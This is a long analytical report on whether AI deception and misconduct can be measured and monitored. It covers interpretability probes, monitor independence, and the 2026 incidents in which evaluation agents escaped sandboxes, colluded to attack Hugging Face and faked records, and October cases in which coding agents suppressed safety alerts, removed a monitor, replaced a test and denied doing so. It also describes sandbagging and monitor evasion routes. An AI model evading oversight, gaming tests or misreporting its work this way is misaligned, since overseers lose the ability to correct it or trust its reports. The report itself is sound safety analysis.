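Two teams that set out to detect deception can end up with very different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions used in producing the training examples) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe for all types of deception beat the paper's baseline by 0.032, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Choosing the best probe for each type in hindsight beat the baseline by 0.108. The paper recommends that organisations choose probes for the particular deception they fear. That is sensible in practice, but the results suggest that "deception" covers several quantities.

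A more ambitious approach is to find all the concepts a model uses, so that a regulator could choose among them. Networks seem to represent concepts with combinations of neurons, the individual units whose activations are each one number. Researchers found that many single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and Nguyen, McLean and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example of combinations, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread".

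A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate such combinations. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any piece of text, and then approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. Because it can use only a few entries at a time, each entry tends to stand for something specific, called a feature. The Anthropic team split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text.

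If these features were the model's real building blocks, training the autoencoder again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting values. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The overlap depended on the type of autoencoder, but they saw the problem in three language models and at several layers. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

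A regulator might respond by accepting only features that keep reappearing. This would still leave about 39,000 in the example, but it would exclude any dangerous concept among the other 70%. A feature that reappears in every run can also have a misleading label. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers labelled "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

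Explanations of how a network calculates its answer can also conflict. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true". One way to compute this is to check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for A without B, then for B without A. The two methods always give the same answer. The researchers found several valid explanations in every case, and the standard tests did not single one out.

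These networks were tiny, and a large model that has to perform thousands of tasks may leave less room for rival explanations. A regulator doesn't need a unique explanation, only a quantity that has the same value under every valid one, just as different correct maps of a hill all give the same height. Nobody has demonstrated such a quantity for deception.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

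In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. One of the field's best-known examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects a pointed V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces, but not to a snail's shell.

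Cammarata found similar patterns in language models. Thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while researchers don't yet understand 2% to 4%.

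Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons describe a model's calculations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so an explanation using neurons needn't involve more parts.

Readable neurons would remove one reason that instruments give different readings. Two laboratories that examine the same neuron in the same model on the same text will get essentially the same number, because the neuron is part of the model and neither laboratory has to train an autoencoder to find it. They may still disagree about what the neuron means, as with the cat-and-car neuron. The meaning also may not carry over to the next model, because a newly trained network has a new set of neurons.

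Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and doesn't regard the work as a significant change to the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda also worries that nobody could guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. The unexplained 2% to 4% of poles matters for the same reason, and would amount to 40,000 to 80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons.

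In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The comparable figure is now about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons. This is a large improvement, but thezvi warns that the popular comparison of 1.7% with 90% mixes different measurements.

Cammarata thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one vague concept, since each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could mean. On this view, "deception" is only a first approximation, and a closer look would reveal smaller parts that matter for safety. If so, a regulator might eventually get several well-defined quantities to measure in place of deception.

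### Does the calibration hold when conditions change?

Google DeepMind's probes show how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the situation. The table gives the share of cyberattack requests that each method missed. Kramár and colleagues had trained both probes mostly on short requests and never on very long ones.

| Type of request | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
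|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that an AI model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A developer who had tested the linear probe only on short requests would have reported a recall of about 86%. On very long prompts, it caught fewer than 1% of attacks because it averages scores across the whole prompt. If 20 suspicious tokens score 4 each and the other 899,980 tokens score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The improved probe averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest result, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

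So engineers can find and fix a calibration failure when they have labelled examples of the new situation. But several results in the table are poor, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the probe. These probes are also designed to detect misuse by people, and a user can't edit Gemini's activations directly. A probe for the model's own misconduct has to work on a system that may behave differently because it has information about the probe.

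Deception probes have had similar trouble with new situations. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on examples like their training data, but the best score on two unfamiliar sets combined was 0.722. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a set where the instructions determined whether an answer was deceptive, as they had in training, but none scored above 0.706 on a set where the deception was in what the model wrote.

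A probe's readings can even be reversed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the type of falsehood they were trained on. But one scored about 0.28 on other types, meaning it usually rated the honest statement as more deceptive than the dishonest one.

Training probes on more varied text can help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean tests became fragile when the style of the text changed. After training on a mixture of styles, probes averaged about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that some failures come from narrow training data rather than a limit of probes themselves. However, a new motive for lying is a bigger change than a new style, and developers can't collect examples of every motive in advance.

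Changing the model also disturbs the measurement. Truthfulness Spectrum compared base models with the chat models trained from them. Probes transferred much better between ordinary falsehoods and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the base models. The later training had apparently made the models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood. A developer would therefore have to recheck a probe after each round of training, even if the architecture stayed the same.

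Cooney and colleagues trained separate detectors for each model. The detectors that didn't read written reasoning had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but 0.65 or lower on lies that models had learned in training. Across 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters, the detectors did better on requested lies when the models were more capable. Nobody has shown that this trend holds for lies learned in training.

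Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration mistake in a well-known deception probe from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. The probe's reported recall was at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it fell to 73.2% when they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. An inspector relying on the published figure would expect the probe to miss at most four lies in a hundred, when the corrected figure implies about 27.

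### Where would a safe limit come from?

Unlike the position of the top of the fuel, a probe's threshold depends on how its makers weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights make sense for a product whose users are nearly all harmless. A developer more worried about attacks would choose different weights and get a different threshold from the same probe.

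Nobody has a theory that links a probe's score to how much harm a model might do. A probe's scale depends on its training, so a score of 0.8 on one model and 0.6 on another doesn't mean the first is more deceptive.

A regulator could instead ask for a level of confidence. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a developer claiming, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. Their best detector of its type for GLM 5.1, a large open model, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on requested lies, the easier type to detect. If it is right 91% of the time about both liars and honest models, and an auditor starts out thinking the two equally likely, a clean result leaves a 9% chance that the model is lying, which is too high to support a 95% claim. Repeating the question wouldn't necessarily help, since the detector might make the same mistake every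 time.

Setting a minimum recall or g-mean² avoids the need for a physical limit. But these figures measure how well a monitor did on a set of tests, and they depend on correct labels for those tests.

### Is monitoring advanced AI impossible?

A sceptic can accept all the good results and still expect the measurements to fail when they matter most. On this view, high scores mostly show that researchers can recognise lies they produced themselves. Unlike water, which is unaffected by its gauge, a model can change when it is trained against a measurement. A developer who penalised a model whenever a deception probe fired could end up with a model that still deceives but no longer triggers the probe, much as OpenAI's penalties on written reasoning hid cheating without ending it. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, and consider doing so an important next step.

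*Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that accurate monitoring of advanced AI is impossible. The paper defines monitorability as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities accurately for any input, so that people can intervene before harm occurs. It argues that people react far more slowly than computers and may not understand what a more intelligent system is doing. It also argues that a capability can stay unknown until someone happens to supply the input that brings it out, that a system could cooperate until it was powerful enough to stop cooperating, and that the outcome of some complex processes can be found only by running them step by step.

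Goldwasser and colleagues gave the most rigorous argument that inspecting a model's internals can't guarantee, in general, that nobody has tampered with it. They showed that someone who controls a classifier's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change its decisions, and that no efficient method can distinguish the altered classifier from a normal one, even with full access to its code.

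Monitoring may still be possible, because a monitor has to deliver far less than the definition asks for. Nuclear engineers can tell when the water level in a pool is falling, even though they can't predict every way the pool might lose water. Similarly, a regulator might need to know within 15 minutes that an agent has used a stolen password, but wouldn't need to have predicted it. A process with no shortcut can still have properties that are easy to measure. For example, a simple gauge shows the pressure in a tank of gas, though nobody can follow every molecule.

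The backdoor result covers a trainer who deliberately plants a backdoor. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors, or that a network log would miss the resulting actions. Many of the paper's other points describe monitoring as difficult, slow or expensive, which are reasons to limit what a developer deploys until monitoring catches up. Yampolskiy also recommends complete logs, AI systems that check one another and monitoring that adapts as the system changes, all of which would be pointless if partial monitoring had no value.

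The argument does establish that a developer can't use a clean reading from any instrument to show that a model has no dangerous ability or intention of any kind.

### Regulating by imperfect proxies

Medicine and engineering have long relied on measurements that only roughly track what people care about. Doctors treat high blood pressure because it predicts strokes, although many people with high readings never have one. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on Cammarata's work, points out that engineers ran steam engines for decades before thermodynamics explained them. They could test a boiler above its working pressure without a theory of heat.

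*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) makes a similar case for AI. Nanda's team gave up trying to understand models completely and now judges its methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks related to safety. One inspiration was Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, where a simple adjustment to the activations worked better than more complex methods. Taylor and colleagues see methods that read a model's internals as a promising backstop. They note that developers are starting to use simple probes in products, but consider more advanced methods too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

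Researchers can validate medical proxies because they can count the outcome. Trials have shown that treatments which lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. Without such trials, plausible proxies have misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a large US trial, patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed the irregular beats.

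Training a model until its deception probe gives low readings carries the same risk, and no record establishes hidden intent the way a death certificate establishes a death. The argument for using proxies is therefore strong for misuse, where experts can label requests, and for misconduct that leaves a record. It supports using a deception probe to choose which sessions to examine more closely, as OpenAI uses its first layer, but not treating a low reading as evidence of honesty until someone has compared such readings with what models later did.

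### What would count as a stable quantity

Hidden ability may be a better candidate than deception, because its definition need not refer to intent. It is the gap between a model's test score and the score it can reach. Cooney and colleagues' model did badly at maths only in English, so researchers can measure its gap by asking the same questions in another language and use the model as a calibration standard.

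To show that they can measure this gap, two teams would build instruments separately and by different methods, perhaps one using probes and the other using neurons. A third party would give them models with hidden gaps of various sizes, and some with none, without revealing which was which. The teams' estimates would have to agree with each other and with the true gaps. The estimates would also have to remain accurate on the next generation of models, in unfamiliar subjects, and on models that developers had trained to conceal the gap from such instruments. If a team had to adjust its instrument for each new model, it would need a way to do so without knowing the size of that model's gap.

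The teams should also be able to change the quantity and see the effect. If they suppress the activity that their instrument measures and the model's test score rises to its true level, they have probably found part of the cause of the low score. If the score doesn't move, the instrument may be measuring a side effect that could disappear in the next model.

A safe limit could then follow from the test itself. When OpenAI asked Astra to do badly on its test of dangerous knowledge, the model scored about 16 points below its true level. An instrument that could measure this gap from that performance alone would let a regulator work out the true score and require the safeguards that suit it.

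## Can monitors be kept independent and working in a severe incident?

No single signal covers every kind of misbehaviour, so developers combine monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The benefit depends on how often the monitors miss the same cases, and on whether they are running when misbehaviour occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI had monitors that could probably have caught its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, but it had not applied them to the tests the agents were taking. In October, two of its agents weakened monitoring systems during routine programming.

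### Four kinds of independence

Monitors can be independent in four ways, and a severe incident can test all of them:

- Independence from the system being watched means that the agent can't switch the monitor off, change its settings or edit the records it reads.
- Independence between monitors means that a flaw or a piece of false evidence that defeats one of them doesn't defeat the rest.
- Independence of power and infrastructure means that monitors don't all rely on the same servers, passwords, storage and networks. The NRC had this in mind when it required separate power supplies for a fuel pool's permanent gauges.
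- Independence of people means that whoever receives an alert can judge it and stop the work without the approval of a team that wants the work to continue.

One kind of independence doesn't guarantee the others. Two monitors may be built by different companies and read different evidence, but if both send their alerts through one messaging account that the agent can change, the agent could stop the alerts from both.

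### What a second monitor adds

Engineers distinguish redundancy (having more than one of something) from diversity (having different kinds). Two copies of the same monitor protect a developer when one server crashes, but both copies miss the same problems. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Fukushima had backup diesel generators for every reactor, and the tsunami knocked out all but one. The one that kept working was air-cooled and stood in a separate building on higher ground.

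Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which dates from nuclear risk studies in the 1970s. It divides each device's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that affects every device. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. For two monitors that each miss a fraction m of cases:

both miss = β × m + ((1 − β) × m)²

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of misbehaviour. If their misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases get past both. If a fifth of each monitor's misses instead have a shared cause, that cause alone lets 0.2 × 0.10 = 2% of cases past both. The other misses coincide by chance in (0.8 × 0.10)² = 0.64% of cases, so about 2.6% get past both in total.

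| Arrangement (each monitor misses 10%) | Cases that every monitor misses, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One monitor | 100 |
| Two monitors, no shared causes | 10 |
| Two monitors, a fifth of misses shared | 26 |
| Three monitors, a fifth of misses shared by all | 21 |
| Two monitors, a tenth of misses shared | 18 |

Adding a third monitor with the same weakness helps less than halving the shared fraction, because all three monitors still miss the 20 cases with a common cause. A developer would therefore often gain more from finding out what its monitors have in common than from adding another of the same kind.

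Nuclear engineers can estimate beta from decades of equipment failures. AI developers have no comparable record, and an estimate based on routine operation could be far too low for a severe incident. Monitors that miss different cases in normal use could all stop at once if an agent took control of a server they shared.

Beta also varies with the type of misbehaviour. For example, when Astra hid its deliberate errors on OpenAI's test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading its reasoning missed most of them because the text contained little evidence of them. A second monitor reading the same text would probably miss most of the same errors, even if a different company had built it.

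### Shared evidence and shared models

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studies what makes monitors fail together. It uses a task with a known right answer, in which an agent proposes to pay a supplier and several monitors approve or refuse the payment.

Zanolini built twelve monitors from four small open models made by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google. Each model served as three monitors, one reading the invoice, one the company's own file on the supplier, and one the supplier's web portal. The three monitors built on Meta's model would tend to fail together if the model family mattered most, and the four that read the invoice would tend to fail together if the evidence mattered most.

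After a pilot study, Zanolini fixed the predictions, then tested them on 6,560 new items, including attacks designed to mislead the monitors. Zanolini counted monitors as failing together if the same attack misled each of them on at least half of the payments.

Wrong approvals depended mostly on the evidence a monitor read. Monitors that approved the same frauds always read the same record, and for each record, these monitors came from all four model families. This is partly a result of the design, since a false record can't mislead a monitor that never reads it. Still, using four companies' models gave no reliable protection when all four relied on one record.

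Wrong refusals spread across model families and records. These failures also had a shared input. All twelve monitors read the agent's own explanation of the payment, and when Zanolini hid that explanation, wrong refusals fell almost to their normal rate. Human reviewers of AI-written code also receive the agent's account of its work along with the code and tend to accept its stated intent, according to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis that Help Net Security reported in June.

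Zanolini then compared two ways to combine the monitors' verdicts. One counted approvals, and the other required approvals from monitors that had read at least two different records. They stopped fraud equally well, but the best counting rule blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while the two-record rule blocked 0.9%.

The arrangement failed its hardest test because, under one attack, the only monitors still approving payments all read the same record. No rule for combining these twelve monitors could therefore both stop every fraud and allow every correct payment under all the attacks. Adding a simple program that compares the payment's details with the company's file fixed this for the attacks in the study. Persuasion can't change the program's result, but a false entry in the file would still make it wrong.

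In a less formal follow-up, three closed models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5) and one open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, showed the same pattern for wrong approvals. The closed models resisted nearly all attempts to cause wrong refusals. Opus was more cautious than the other models, refusing 30% of correct payments whose records looked tampered with, while the others refused none.

Most published monitoring designs that Zanolini reviewed give every monitor the same full record of the agent's activity. Zanolini suggests that giving monitors different evidence would help more than using different models. This applies best to actions, such as payments or logins, that someone can check against records the agent doesn't control.

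### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of those went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

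OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates on which somebody noticed something wrong.

| Date | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research environment | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
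| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a software service that the agents shared | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July |

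Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The June warning is the most instructive because the detection worked. The security tool raised an alert, and responders identified the evaluation and found the message board. They had most of the information a function-based rule would have required, but they let the run continue. A rule requiring them to stop unexplained activity might have changed that decision, but a more sensitive detector would not have.

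OpenAI also had no chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, as it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had them on many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, even though the evaluations were among its riskiest activities. It had also deliberately left off several of the safeguards it gives customers, because they would have made the models seem less capable of hacking than they were.

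The sandboxes also all depended on the shared software service, which the agents used to reach one another and the internet. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so they could have accessed any monitor or log kept there. OpenAI's technical report concludes that controls must overlap and be independent of one another, and that developers should expect models to attack the controls.

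### How much the investigation relied on reasoning text

Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on the agents' messages and on transcripts that included their full reasoning. The messages showed how the agents had divided up the work. The reasoning was the best evidence of their motives, and it showed that agents had often recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI also searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of earlier runs, and found that similar rule-breaking had increased during training.

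Even with all this text, the two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI agrees that mistaken beliefs about the scorer led many agents to continue.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully faked part of the record, although only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be correct, because an intact log can accurately record something that an agent has faked. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because the transcripts were so long.

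If the agents had not written down their reasoning, records would still have shown much of what they did, but OpenAI would have known less about why they did it, and therefore about what to change in training.

Outside investigators can depend on a developer in non-technical ways. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used free computing credits and needed its permission to publish non-public details. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

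### Agents that weakened monitoring

The two cases from October involved no attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes what happened.

On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was turning employees' feedback on the messaging service Slack into evaluation tasks. A researcher had told it not to post on Slack. It first concluded that this instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent (an agent it had delegated work to) agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, which it did. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received its warnings.

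On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of one software project into another. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it used looser wording when it passed the job to a subagent, and both it and the subagent then treated that wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

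The second case is an example of common-cause failure. The same agents could edit both the monitor and the test that protected it, so the two safeguards were not as separate as they looked. The subagents also added little protection. One objected but then obeyed, and the other misread the instruction the same way as the agent that gave it.

OpenAI wrote that the agents had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported on 20 October. The company does not know whether the agents were too eager to follow instructions or had some tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The answer matters more for training than for the design of the monitor, because an agent that can switch off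 the monitor leaves people equally uninformed whether it is well-meaning or hostile.

Neither case received the top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages OpenAI's security team, and the system did not automatically stop either run. OpenAI had also seen agents launch other software with monitoring turned off. In those cases the agent was still monitored, but the software it launched was not.

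Auto-Review is an OpenAI model that checks actions by the company's coding agent, Codex, before they take effect. OpenAI has since instructed it to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Under OpenAI's plans, each category of work will also need its own monitoring safety case, and the system will shut down any workload without an adequate one. This rule would address the gap in July, when a whole category of work had no reasoning monitor. It will work only if OpenAI has a complete list of its workloads and agents can't edit that list, because a workload missing from it would escape the requirement.

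### How OpenAI monitors its models now

Diario TI reports that by late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was also monitoring all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of other models above the level of GPT-5.5 Thinking. The system has the four layers described at the start: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a final step that compares transcripts with network records.

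NDTV Profit adds that, for frontier training runs and Codex traffic, the reviewing model runs after each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. The extra check is useful because a summary might leave out incriminating details. One kind of investigating agent looks for events that need immediate action, such as an escape from a sandbox, and the other looks for behaviour that researchers should study.

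These layers use different kinds of evidence, but they work mostly in sequence. The network records in the last layer can help confirm a suspicion, but they don't help with a case that the reviewing model never passed on. OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring is more independent because it looks for unusual logins and connections without relying on a judgment of the agent's reasoning. It raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July while the reasoning monitors were off. OpenAI is adding more sensors of this kind, along with traps that set off an alarm when an agent touches them.

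OpenAI now also requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert. These rules would stop a run when there is uncertainty like that of 27 June, if the system had rated the alert among the most severe, but they would not have covered the October cases.

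OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is a large improvement, but the monitors may not do as well in the next incident, because OpenAI had used the investigation's findings to improve their recall for this type of behaviour. The agents had also written openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, whereas newer models such as Astra write down less of their reasoning.

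The incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence because nobody staged it. After OpenAI's monitors caught the model, the company paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened containment. One success is little evidence of what share of incidents the monitors detect, since any they missed might still be undiscovered.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week outside review found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The reviewers had deep access to the system as it stood on 21 July.

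OpenAI uses other safeguards alongside monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It depends heavily on containment and monitoring during training, but more on the model's own good behaviour once people use the model for practical work. Good behaviour is the one safeguard that can't be independent of the model, because it has already failed by the time the model starts to misbehave.

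### The case for monitoring a model with its relative

A strict independence rule might forbid a developer from using one of its own models to monitor another. The main argument against this is that only a very capable model can follow what a frontier agent is doing. A reviewer that doesn't understand a complicated code change will either miss the harm in it or flag everything it finds confusing.

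Suppose an unrelated, weaker monitor understands 70% of an agent's work and catches 90% of the misconduct in that part, for a recall of 63%. A monitor closely related to the agent understands 95% of the work but shares some of the agent's blind spots, so it catches only 80% of the misconduct in that part, for a recall of 76%. Banning related monitors would leave the developer with the worse one. If the two monitors' misses were independent, using both would leave about 9% of the misconduct undetected.

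Secrecy is another reason for developers to monitor a model with a related one. Developers guard their models' raw reasoning closely, and OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty excerpts of its models' reasoning. Few companies would send all of their models' reasoning to a rival's model. They could run another organisation's open model on their own servers, but they would then be limited to that model's abilities.

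OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its newest model at the time, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

Zanolini's results partly support this approach, because sharing a record affected wrong approvals more than sharing a model family did. A second monitor from the same family might therefore be acceptable if it read different evidence. But the study did not test whether a model judges others in its family more leniently, and its monitors never read an agent's reasoning. Zanolini also cites earlier research in which language models gave the same wrong answers far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In the October case, two agents accepted the same bad reason for removing a monitor, and a reviewer from the same family might have accepted it too.

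A regulator could allow the main monitor to be a model related to the one it monitors, but require at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on the monitor's judgement. Simple programs could check whether a monitor is running, whether its settings have changed and whether its alerts reach a person. They can't recognise subtle sabotage, but they would flag a disabled alarm whatever reason was given for disabling it.

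Even an unrelated monitor can lose its independence through training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks how many misalignment flags occur during reinforcement learning and uses the count when deciding, for example, whether to continue or modify a run. This is sensible, but over many such decisions it could favour models that trigger fewer flags without behaving better. A developer could guard against this by keeping one monitor out of all training decisions and comparing its findings with those of the others.

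### Evidence of sufficient independence

The most direct measurement is how often one monitor misses the cases that another has missed. For two monitors that each miss 10% of cases, this rate is 10% if they are independent and about 26% in the beta-factor example. If it is 100%, the second monitor adds nothing. Small tests can't distinguish 10% from 26%, because in 100 staged cases both monitors would miss about one case at the lower rate and two or three at the higher. In 1,000 cases, the expected numbers are 10 and 26. Evaluators would also need separate rates for each type of misbehaviour, since a good average could hide that every monitor misses sandbagging.

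Testing whether monitors miss the same cases reveals little about the infrastructure they share. To find it, a developer could list the model, evidence, servers, passwords, alert channel and responsible staff that each monitor depends on. Anything listed for more than one monitor could cause them to fail together. Outside assessors could then disable a shared component without warning and check whether any alarm still reaches a person.

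The test has to confirm that the alert reaches that person. On 3 October, the monitor was still running and recording findings, so a check that it was switched on would have found nothing wrong. A developer could regularly stage a harmless violation and stop the workload if the alert didn't arrive.

To establish that a monitor is independent of the agent, a developer should first show that the agent has no permission to alter the monitor. The developer should also test agents on ordinary jobs that the monitor makes harder to complete. OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations to investigate the October cases. One version of a job might include an inconvenient monitor, and the other an equally inconvenient component with no safety role. If agents removed the monitor more often than the other component, this would suggest a tendency to evade oversight, while equal rates would suggest general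 carelessness.

The people who respond to alerts need testing too. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no one named in companies' public documents as having the power to pause or restrict a model. An assessor could stage an ambiguous alert like the one of 27 June, at an inconvenient hour, and record who made the decision, whether that person needed the research team's consent and how long the agents kept running.

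A developer would have to repeat these tests whenever it introduced a new model. The same researchers point out that a monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model to the new one until someone updates them. Staff may also drop monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, even though a rule for a rare and severe event should flag nothing for years.

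## Can compliance be specified and demonstrated?

A regulator could write a precise monitoring requirement for AI agents today, and a developer could show compliance with several of its clauses. Records can show whether monitors cover an agent's work and how quickly an alert reaches a person. But there is no accepted way to show that a monitor would catch a model that chooses to hide what it is doing, or that misbehaviour staged for a test resembles real misbehaviour.

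### Starting from decisions

Whoever oversees an agent can let it continue, restrict it, stop it or investigate what it did. Information is worth requiring if it could change which of these the overseer chooses, as with the three water levels in the NRC's pool order. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so.

Safety engineers have a method for working out what information a decision needs, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. For example, a thermostat beside an oven may measure the temperature perfectly, switch off the heating and leave the rest of the house freezing. The analysis has four steps:

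1. List the losses that nobody would accept, and the hazards (dangerous states of the system) that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, with the commands each controller can give and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too short or too long a time.
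4. Work out what could cause each dangerous command or omission, including missing, late or misleading feedback.

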